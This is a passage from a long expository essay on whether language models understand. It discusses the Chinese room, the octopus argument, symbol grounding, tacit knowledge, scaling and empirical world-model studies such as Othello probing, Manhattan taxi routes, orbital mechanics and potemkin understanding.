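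Salvaggio's charge is more convincing for work such as consoling a lonely person than for work where something outside the conversation decides whether the answer is right. He himself says that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of a computer-checked proof. He also exaggerates when he says that engineers design language models explicitly to deceive people who judge minds by behaviour. Developers usually train chatbots to admit that they are AI, and GPT-4.5 lost most of its Turing test games without a written persona.

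Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, denies that people and language models are comparable. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, so there is no rival explanation to consider, but for a language model there is one, the statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci would accept that a system has artificial general intelligence only on evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

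No machine could provide such evidence, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. By that standard, people would also fail once neuroscientists had explained how the brain works. The phrase "predicting tokens" also describes a network's output but explains little about how the network produces it. To predict the last line of a new proof, a network may have to work out the proof. Vannacci concedes that the internal steps are hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers don't understand why their systems succeeded.

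### When critics raise the standard

Researchers now use the term "AI effect" for the habit of discounting an ability once a machine has it. Turing had already met people who lost interest in an ability once they heard how a machine might do it, and who thought the method, whatever it was, "really rather base". He also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing something really new.

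Douglas Hofstadter, who later supervised Mitchell's doctorate, predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

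The Turing test is also losing its standing as a measure of intelligence. Pantsar notes in *Intelligence is not deception* (2025) that earlier reports of programs passing it had relatively little effect. In August 2024, Mitchell wrote in *Science* that the test would probably become "yet another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence" (quoted in *What I Read*, 2024). Two years later, another article in *Science* recommended that researchers stop asking whether AI can imitate or match a human (described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test*, 2026).

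Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, complains in Long Now's *Life Intelligence Consciousness* that the most extreme critics would never call a model intelligent, whatever it did. The lack of a clear definition also causes practical problems. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of experts confirmed it. Someone would have to decide what the panel should count as AGI.

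The critics reply that dropping chess as a test was sensible, given what they learned from Deep Blue. A person who plays brilliant chess can also hold a conversation and cook dinner, so chess skill is a reasonable sign of wider ability in people. Deep Blue could do neither, which showed that chess skill isn't such a sign in machines.

In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) makes the same case about examinations. A model may have seen the questions in training, whereas nobody expects a law student to have memorised the bar exam. GPT-4 did much better on one set of programming problems published before its training data ended than on later ones. Small changes in wording could also matter. A business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on a question, but when Mitchell tested the same concept in different words, the answer was incoherent. Some image classifiers had learned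 to detect skin cancer partly from the ruler that doctors tend to place beside a suspicious mole. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she adds "approximate retrieval", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for constructing an answer from similar questions and answers.

These were strong reasons to distrust scores in 2023, but they apply much less when a model solves a previously unsolved problem, since there was no answer to retrieve. New tests aren't always evidence of the AI effect either. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, introduced a harder exam because models had passed 90% on the popular older ones, and scores that high hardly distinguish one model from another.

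Even where critics have unfairly changed their standards, the old standards weren't necessarily right. Pointing out the change removes an excuse for dismissing machines, but it doesn't show that they understand, create or learn. It also gives critics a reason to state in advance what would satisfy them.

### More computation instead of more theory

Turing blamed many of the supposed limits of machines on their small memories. He thought the complaint that a machine's behaviour had little variety just meant that it couldn't store much. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, made a broader claim in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and which they enjoy, but progress eventually levels off. Then a general method, based on search or learning, overtakes them by using far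 more computation. He believed such methods win because the price of computation keeps falling.

His examples included chess, Go and a speech recognition competition that the US Defense Department's research agency sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on what people knew about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used statistical models that needed much more calculation, and these did better. Deep learning has since continued this trend. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that deep learning's successes vindicate finding and exploiting patterns in data, as opposed to programming the right responses in advance.

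If Sutton is right, general methods with more computation and data should also produce the abilities that machines still lack, such as learning on the job or working in an unfamiliar kitchen, without anyone first needing an explicit theory of common sense. It would count against him if performance on such tasks stayed flat while developers increased computation a hundredfold, or if a system with a lot of built-in human knowledge beat the general learners and stayed ahead as computation grew.

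The lesson doesn't specify how much computation is enough, and the amount can be very large. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found in 2020 that a language model's average prediction error (the −log p that training lowers) fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used. Ten times the computation therefore lowered the error by only about 11%, and halving the error would take about 2²⁰, or a million, times as much, so developers can't rely on size alone. This doesn't mean progress will be slow, because a small drop in error can bring a large gain in useful ability, and better methods reduce the computation needed.

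*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scaling can't solve six problems and that language models have made no progress on any of them: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The claim of no progress is too strong, since agents now carry out software projects that require planning and that models from a few years ago couldn't have done. It is more plausible for continual learning and data efficiency, because a model still needs far more words to learn from than a child hears.

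Sutton isn't sure that language models fit his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The transformer was a new idea before it was a general method. If every successful idea counts as a general method afterwards, the lesson can't be refuted and predicts nothing, so its defenders need to say beforehand which methods they mean.

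### AI that helps to build AI

Turing expected that machines would soon help to write their own programs and improve them by observing the results. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good went further and imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

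The current argument doesn't need such a machine to begin with. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If models do some of this work, better models arrive sooner and can do more of it. Suppose that ten steps remain, that each would take two years at today's pace, and that each completed step makes research 1.5 times as fast. The total is then

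2 × (1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5² + … + 1/1.5⁹) ≈ 5.9 years,

instead of twenty. Someone who agrees with Mitchell about how much is left to do could therefore still expect the goals fairly soon.

The calculation depends on the steps being equally hard. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the gain disappears and every step takes two years again. Work that AI can't speed up also sets a limit. If models do 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only

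1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast, and it could never go more than five times as fast however quick the models became. The slow part might be waiting for a large training run to finish, or deciding which experiments are worth the money.

Faster research will bring these goals closer only if it is also the right kind of research. Someone who believes that a program trained on text can't understand anything will expect the speed-up only to produce better imitations of understanding sooner.

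## The case that programs trained on text cannot understand

People who hold this view accept that language models keep improving, but they think more progress of the present kind will never produce understanding. Schank and McCarthy, by contrast, expected that the right ideas would produce machines that understand, however long it took. The critics disagree about whether what is missing is the physical powers of a brain, a link between words and the world, or the knowledge that people can't put into words.

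### The Chinese room

Schank's story programs at Yale could answer questions about details a story left out. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could be asked whether he ate it and would answer that he hadn't. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) named this position "strong AI" and set out to refute it. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of programs as tools for studying the mind.

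Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then gets a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes. A third batch comes with rules for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well. He understands that an English story is about a hamburger, but he produces the Chinese answers only by matching shapes.

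The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a summary that Searle wrote thirty years later, which makes the premises easier to see:

1. A program consists entirely of formal rules, which deal with symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about something, a property that philosophers call intentionality.
3. Formal rules alone can't produce contents.
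4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

The room is meant to support premise 3, since the man in it has everything that a program could give a computer and still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded only that nothing could understand purely because it runs the right program. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he left open whether a machine made of other materials could do so too.

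### The systems reply and the robot reply

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they think the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the work in his head and leave the room. The man would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

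That answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a process inside him understands, which is doubtful. Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand. Someone who memorised it could play a whole game without knowing that the symbols stood for chess moves, yet it would be odd to say that no chess was going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. None of the neurons would understand English, so they would wrongly find it implausible that they understood it together.

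The Chinese room thought experiment also understates how much computation is involved. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A man doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce that token. Speed may not matter in principle, but few people can have reliable intuitions about what a process of that size would or wouldn't understand.

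Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to think the system understands is that its answers are right, and the two sides dispute whether right answers are enough. He added that the stomach also processes information on some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything. He was right that the reply doesn't prove that the system understands, but it does show that we can't conclude the system doesn't understand just because the man doesn't.

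Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that they were conceding that symbol manipulation alone isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, matching shapes as before, without knowing that some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs. Searle's answer has the same weakness as his one about memorising the rules, because if the robot is what understands, it hardly matters that the man inside doesn't know what the symbols are connected to.

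### Whether the argument also rules out brains

Searle thought that even a program that simulated every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker reading a story wouldn't understand Chinese. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern in which the nerve cells fire but leaves out the brain's physical power to produce understanding.

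But the parts of a brain don't seem to understand anything either. No single neuron understands English, and neither do the chemicals that pass between neurons. The brain also never touches a hamburger. It receives electrical pulses from the eyes and tongue, much as the man in the robot receives symbols from a camera. If finding no understanding in the parts proved that the whole doesn't understand, it would also prove that people don't.

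Searle avoided that result by starting from the fact that people do understand. He believed that programs by themselves don't produce understanding, so he concluded that brains, which do, must have some further power. But he never identified this power, and he said that whether other materials could also have it was an empirical question. A computer running a program is a physical object too, so it might have the power, but nobody can check until someone describes what the power is.

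### The octopus

Linguists have a different argument, about what a program can learn from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as sounds, ink or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to get across by using it. To understand is to work out i from e. Someone who hears the advice "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to realise that a "China trip" is a person who has just been to China. The argument then goes as follows:

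1. Meaning links expressions to intents, which concern things outside language.
2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn how two things are linked by observing only one of them.
4. Therefore, a system that trains only on predicting text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a rope or a coconut, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in response to similar messages. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases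 A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They thought more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot will advise A to back away slowly without running, and it can find faults in the design of a catapult.

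That reason has turned out to be wrong, because language models, unlike Maudlin's look-up table, don't depend on stored replies. They also learn from far more language than the octopus, which overheard only two people. Their training text includes knot manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. But today's chatbots aren't trained on form alone, so their success doesn't clearly refute the original claim.

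### Meaning that readers supply

Bender has since focused more on why fluent text is so convincing. She argues that readers work out what the writer must have wanted to convey, given what the two know about each other, rather than unpacking a meaning stored in the words. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, which they do by reflex, even when a machine produced it.

Bender's example is the chatbot ELIZA, which could turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender thinks today's chatbots are more complex but still only manipulate form. In her view, the chat format and the use of "I" strengthen the illusion of understanding.

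This explains a good deal about conversation, where the reader decides whether a reply makes sense. It would explain why A was happy with "Cool idea, great job!" But if A built a catapult to the octopus's own design and it threw coconuts, her generous reading wouldn't explain why it worked. The illusion also depends on who is asking. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An expert looking for mistakes is much less likely to fill in the meaning for the machine.

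Bender herself mentions a task that seems to require more than a charitable reader. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" most likely means the police. If the verb is "advocated" instead of "feared", "they" most likely means the protestors. A translator into French has to know which group is meant to choose the right pronoun. Bender says that patterns in text can approximate the answer but that the general case requires understanding. Language models now usually get such sentences right, so she needs a way to distinguish understanding from a very good approximation of it.

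### How words could get their meaning

Bender and Koller discuss an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of connecting symbols to anything other than symbols.

One response is that a lot of meaning lies in the relations among words. The writer Robert Wright gives a simplified example in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*. Score each animal for how deadly and how fast it is, so that a rattlesnake is (8, 3), a scorpion (5, 2) and a tiger (10, 10). The distance from rattlesnake to scorpion is then

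√((8 − 5)² + (3 − 2)²) ≈ 3.2,

and the distance from rattlesnake to tiger is about 7.3, so the numbers put the rattlesnake nearer to the scorpion. A language model represents each word with thousands of such numbers, though most of them have no tidy label like "speed". As Wright told Mounk in a 2026 interview, nobody tells the model what any word means. It learns to predict what looks like gibberish and ends up with a representation of meaning.

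Bender and Koller accept that networks learn which words are similar, but they call this only a weak reflection of meaning, because nothing ties the numbers that represent "rattlesnake" to any snake. This problem is less serious the more relations there are between words. A map of two unnamed roads crossing could fit almost anywhere, but a detailed map of a whole country fits only one place, even without names. Some gaps would remain even then. If people on a mirror-image Earth called the side with the heart "left", their books would read practically the same as ours, so nobody could learn from reading alone which side is left, though a single labelled photograph would be enough to show them.

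Wright's conclusion that language models have refuted the Chinese room argument is too strong. Searle wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs, and the man in the room could also do a neural network's arithmetic by hand. But premise 3 is less obvious now that formal operations have produced numbers that work much like the content of a word.

Developers also now train many models on images as well as text, so a model can name an apple seen through a phone's camera. Bender and Koller expected this kind of data to help, and said that a system could learn meaning to the extent that the added data captured what speakers intended. They also argued that a model trained only on the text of Java programs could not learn what the programs do. When colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs, Bender and Koller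 agreed that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Developers now provide much more of this grounding by rewarding models for writing code that passes its tests.

So the octopus argument, on its own terms, doesn't rule out understanding in today's leading models. The remaining question is how much of the world images, actions and test results cover. But Cheryl Chen, a Harvard philosopher, says in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT isn't. A person who says that it's raining, for example, has usually felt rain. Searle thought that pictures from a camera would add nothing, because to the man in the room they are just more symbols.

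The Harvard Gazette also describes Hilary Putnam's imagined ant, whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people wouldn't say the ant had drawn him, since it knows nothing about him. The comparison is less damaging to language models than it seems, because the ant's picture is a coincidence, while what a model writes about Churchill depends on text written by people who knew about him. Most people alive today also know him only through words and pictures.

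### Knowledge that people can't write down

The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks that the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the things people know but can't put into words. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, a book that its publisher announced in July 2026, blames Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. The announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes him on the main steps:

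1. A computer can process only data and instructions that have a physical encoding.
2. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, which he calls the representation problem.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. Therefore, larger networks won't produce it.

Denning uses "tacit knowledge" to mean common sense, everyday dealings with other people, feelings and perceptions, practical skills, and culture. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully. He also cites Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense facts over forty years without making expert systems as good as experts. In a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, he and B. Scot Rousse applied the argument to language models. They thought a program was unlikely to infer tacit knowledge from what people have written, because people are mostly unaware of this knowledge and can't write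 about it.

But people's writing contains traces of knowledge they can't state. English speakers write "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could give the rule, and language models have learned the order from many examples. Cyc's failure is evidence against writing common sense down fact by fact, but not against learning it from such traces.

Premise 2 also assumes that machines can't store knowledge nobody can describe. AlphaZero's judgement of a chess position is stored as numbers that no person wrote or can fully explain. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge that people can't understand. If he is right, computers can hold knowledge that nobody can put into words.

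His argument is more convincing for knowledge that leaves few traces in the available data, such as the feel of a bow on a string. Recordings capture some of this and a robot could practise, so it is too early to say how much would stay out of reach. In *Three AI Futures* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Denning questions whether intelligence is computable at all, because nobody knows how to describe, measure and represent skills and context in a form a computer can process. This gap in current knowledge doesn't establish a permanent limit. Rapaport points out that there is no generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation, with the possible exception of conscious experience.

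### Predictions about behaviour and claims about inner states

Some of these claims are about what machines will be able to do, so experiments can count for or against them. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, and Denning expects machines to fall short of human experts in practical skills. Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa proposes in the Harvard Gazette to test whether a model has a stable world model that still works in unfamiliar conditions.

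Searle assumed from the start that the answers from the Chinese room were perfect, so his argument doesn't predict that machines will perform badly, and no test score can confirm or refute it. He agreed that it would be reasonable to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, until one learned that a program explained its behaviour. In 2010 he said he had shown that a program isn't enough for consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this. If understanding has to include an experience of understanding, no known test can detect it in a machine. If it means having a usable world model and acting correctly in new cases, Searle's argument gives no reason to think that machines will fall short.

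Denning's remark that a robot can't grasp how a violinist feels is also about an inner state, whereas his claim about the violinist's skill is about behaviour. It is easy to confuse the two. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) describes a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. A panel of language models gave very different answers from a panel of people. The paper concludes that the intelligence is in the humans, but it also predicts that the models' answers will soon match people's again. Anyone who treats the first result as evidence that the models don't understand should also count a later success as evidence that they do.

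## Whether current systems understand: what the tests show

If understanding means having a usable world model, experimenters can look for signs of it. People who understand a subject can apply its concepts to new cases, and they give the same answer when someone rewords the question. They can also predict what will happen when conditions change and notice mistakes, including their own. Language models now pass many tests of these abilities, but earlier programs passed similar tests without having the abilities.

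### Winograd schemas, reading tests and shortcuts

Bender's sentence about the police and the protestors goes back to an example that Terry Winograd published in the early 1970s. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an exam made up of such sentences, called Winograd schemas. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of these right. But it is hard to write such sentences without giving the answer away. If a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it" was going fast, a program can pick the right answer just because "fast" appears more often near "racing car". Reading tests had the same weakness. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford added a misleading sentence to each passage of a popular reading test, without changing the right answers. The average score of sixteen programs fell from 75% to 36%. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba beat the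 human score on the original version.

A program can pass a test by understanding the text or by finding a shortcut. For example, suppose a question says that Alice has 3 brothers and 2 sisters, and asks how many sisters each brother has. The answer is 3, because Alice is also their sister. A program would also answer 3 if it repeated the first number in the question or always added one to the number of sisters.

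| Question | Right answer | Repeat the first number | Add one to the sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has 3 brothers and 2 sisters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alice has 5 brothers and 2 sisters | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Alex, a boy, has 3 brothers and 2 sisters | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Giving Alice more brothers exposes the program that copies, but the program that adds one still answers correctly and fails only when a boy replaces Alice. A good follow-up question changes the situation so that the shortcut and the right method give different answers. To write one, the examiner needs some idea of what the shortcut might be.

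Language models have failed on this puzzle. When researchers changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters, the success rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose and fell sharply, and for some numbers it was close to zero. A system that represented the family correctly should have done about equally well with all the numbers.

### The same problem in other words

Two descriptions of the same situation should lead to the same conclusions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "Ann is in seat 1 and Carl is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements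 possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time.

In October 2024, researchers at Apple reported a more widely cited failure. When they added a clause with an irrelevant number to school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models did much worse. The researchers took this as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

A repeat of the test in March 2026 suggests another explanation. Apple hadn't released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. At first the drop was similar to Apple's, but many of the new clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. In one, three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change his total. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem whose added clause a sensible reader might have used, leaving 117. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6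 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

The repeat used a model to choose which clauses were fair, which is a weakness because it may have discarded the ones that models handle poorly. Still, people who put a number into an arithmetic problem usually expect the reader to use it, so much of the original drop was probably a fault in the test. The seating result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from models that are more than two years old.

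### A game board inside a network

Researchers can also look inside a network for the world model itself, which is easiest when the network's world is small. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. The transcripts listed only the squares played, in order. Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board, yet the moves it predicted were almost always legal.

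It might have done this using superficial statistics about which squares tend to follow which. To find out, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a second small network that takes the first network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. Its predictions were highly accurate. But a probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so they also edited the activations to match a slightly different board and let the first network continue. It then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

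One doubt remained because the probe was fairly complex and might have computed the board itself. A simpler linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations, had done badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on those categories could also recover the board. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a simple linear edit is also enough to change the predicted moves, which confirms that the represented board helps to cause them.

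*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares an Othello network to a bird that overhears a game and calls out legal moves. If the players found that the bird had laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matched their board, they would conclude that it was keeping track of the game. That seems right, although the network's representation of the board may be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had sometimes learned only enough about the board to predict legal moves.

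### Good directions and a bad map

Vafa and colleagues had already shown in 2024 why legal moves alone are weak evidence. They imagined a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that names columns at random knows nothing about the board. But with *n* rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to *n* discs, and only a full column is illegal. Over all possible positions, the program's move is therefore legal

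n / (n + 1)

of the time, which is 86% for six rows and 99.9% for a thousand. To check whether a program can tell two boards apart, an examiner often has to look several moves ahead. If a column with six places holds three discs on one board and five on another, the next disc fits on both boards, but the one after that fits only on the first.

They applied this idea to taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest", without a map. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, roughly as traffic might change a driver's route, and a third on random wanderings. The network trained on the shortest routes found the best route for 97% of new pairs of places, and all three almost always predicted a legal next turn.

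The networks did poorly on harder tests. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, but the networks mostly treated them differently. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the network trained on the shortest routes, replacing 1% of the turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. They then drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random wanderings. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

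Their conclusion that the networks were very far from having learned the street map now looks wrong for the network trained on random wanderings. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could read the taxi's position from that network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the position in the activations, as if moving the taxi to another intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. Edits with randomly chosen intersections produced that turn 8% of the time.

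The network's internal map was good, but it sometimes misidentified its current position. It stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. Late in a ride that was still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training, the signal for the current position weakened and the network could mistake one intersection for another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

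The table combines results from both papers.

| Routes used in training | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes with 10% forced detours | Intersections readable inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest after random changes | 5% | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wanderings | 50% | 100% | 99.6% |

The network that was best at finding the shortest route had one of the worst maps, probably because the shortest routes show only a small part of how the streets connect. Another network had a good map but produced routes that looked incoherent, so a test of behaviour can mislead in both directions. With a different method, Vafa and colleagues could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time even from the two networks with weaker maps, so those networks did hold some information about position.

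### Orbits without gravity

A taxi network only has to answer the kind of question it trained on. Newton's theory of gravity is valuable because it also answers other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a network could make that step. They trained one on ten million simulated sets of orbits until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, then gave it a small number of correct forces and trained it further to predict the rest. Newton's law for the force between a planet and the sun is

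F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

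They also ran a small test on three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that the numbers were forces. In one prompt, the value at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.00002908, with the sun at the origin. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728, and multiplying it by that value gives 0.0212. The same calculation for the next value also gives 0.0212, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have filled in every gap. Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three could no doubt have stated Newton's law if asked.

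The orbit network failed partly because of its design. As Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton*, it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no initial information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. They instead trained a network on continuous coordinates, adding some noise so that it learned to recover from small errors. A network given 100 earlier positions came to represent the shape of the orbit, much as Johannes Kepler described planets as moving in ellipses, while one given only the last two represented the force, as Newton did.

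The Keplerian network predicted positions more accurately, so training for prediction alone favoured it. Its ellipse is a good world model for predicting where a planet will be next month, but it leaves out the masses and forces needed to predict what would happen if, say, the sun became heavier. Whether a system understands, in the sense of having a usable world model, depends on the questions it has to answer, and a high score on one kind of question is weak evidence of how well it would answer others.

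All these networks were small and learned from a single kind of data, while a language model is trained on physics textbooks as well as lists of numbers. The experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a broad world model. Finding out whether a large language model has one requires separate tests.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' understanding of concepts more directly. Examiners can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write the wrong kind of poem. If a model's misunderstandings are less predictable, it might define a haiku perfectly and still get the poem wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin,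 after the sham villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept they had defined correctly, write their own examples and edit given ones. They got about 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. On the judging task they were wrong about 28% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing counts as 1. GPT-4o, for example, explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't.

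That last step tests whether a model can spot mistakes. In a larger version, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. But reasoning didn't help on every test. When o3-mini wrote new questions about a subject, answered them and marked the answers, its marks were wrong or inconsistent in about a third of cases.

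A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that many students memorise definitions they can't apply. The criticism is fair, since Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. The reply also halves all the failure rates to undo the scaling, but the paper scales only the judging task in that part of the study, so the 40% figure for writing and editing stands. Even the reply's writer doubts that people would fail that often.

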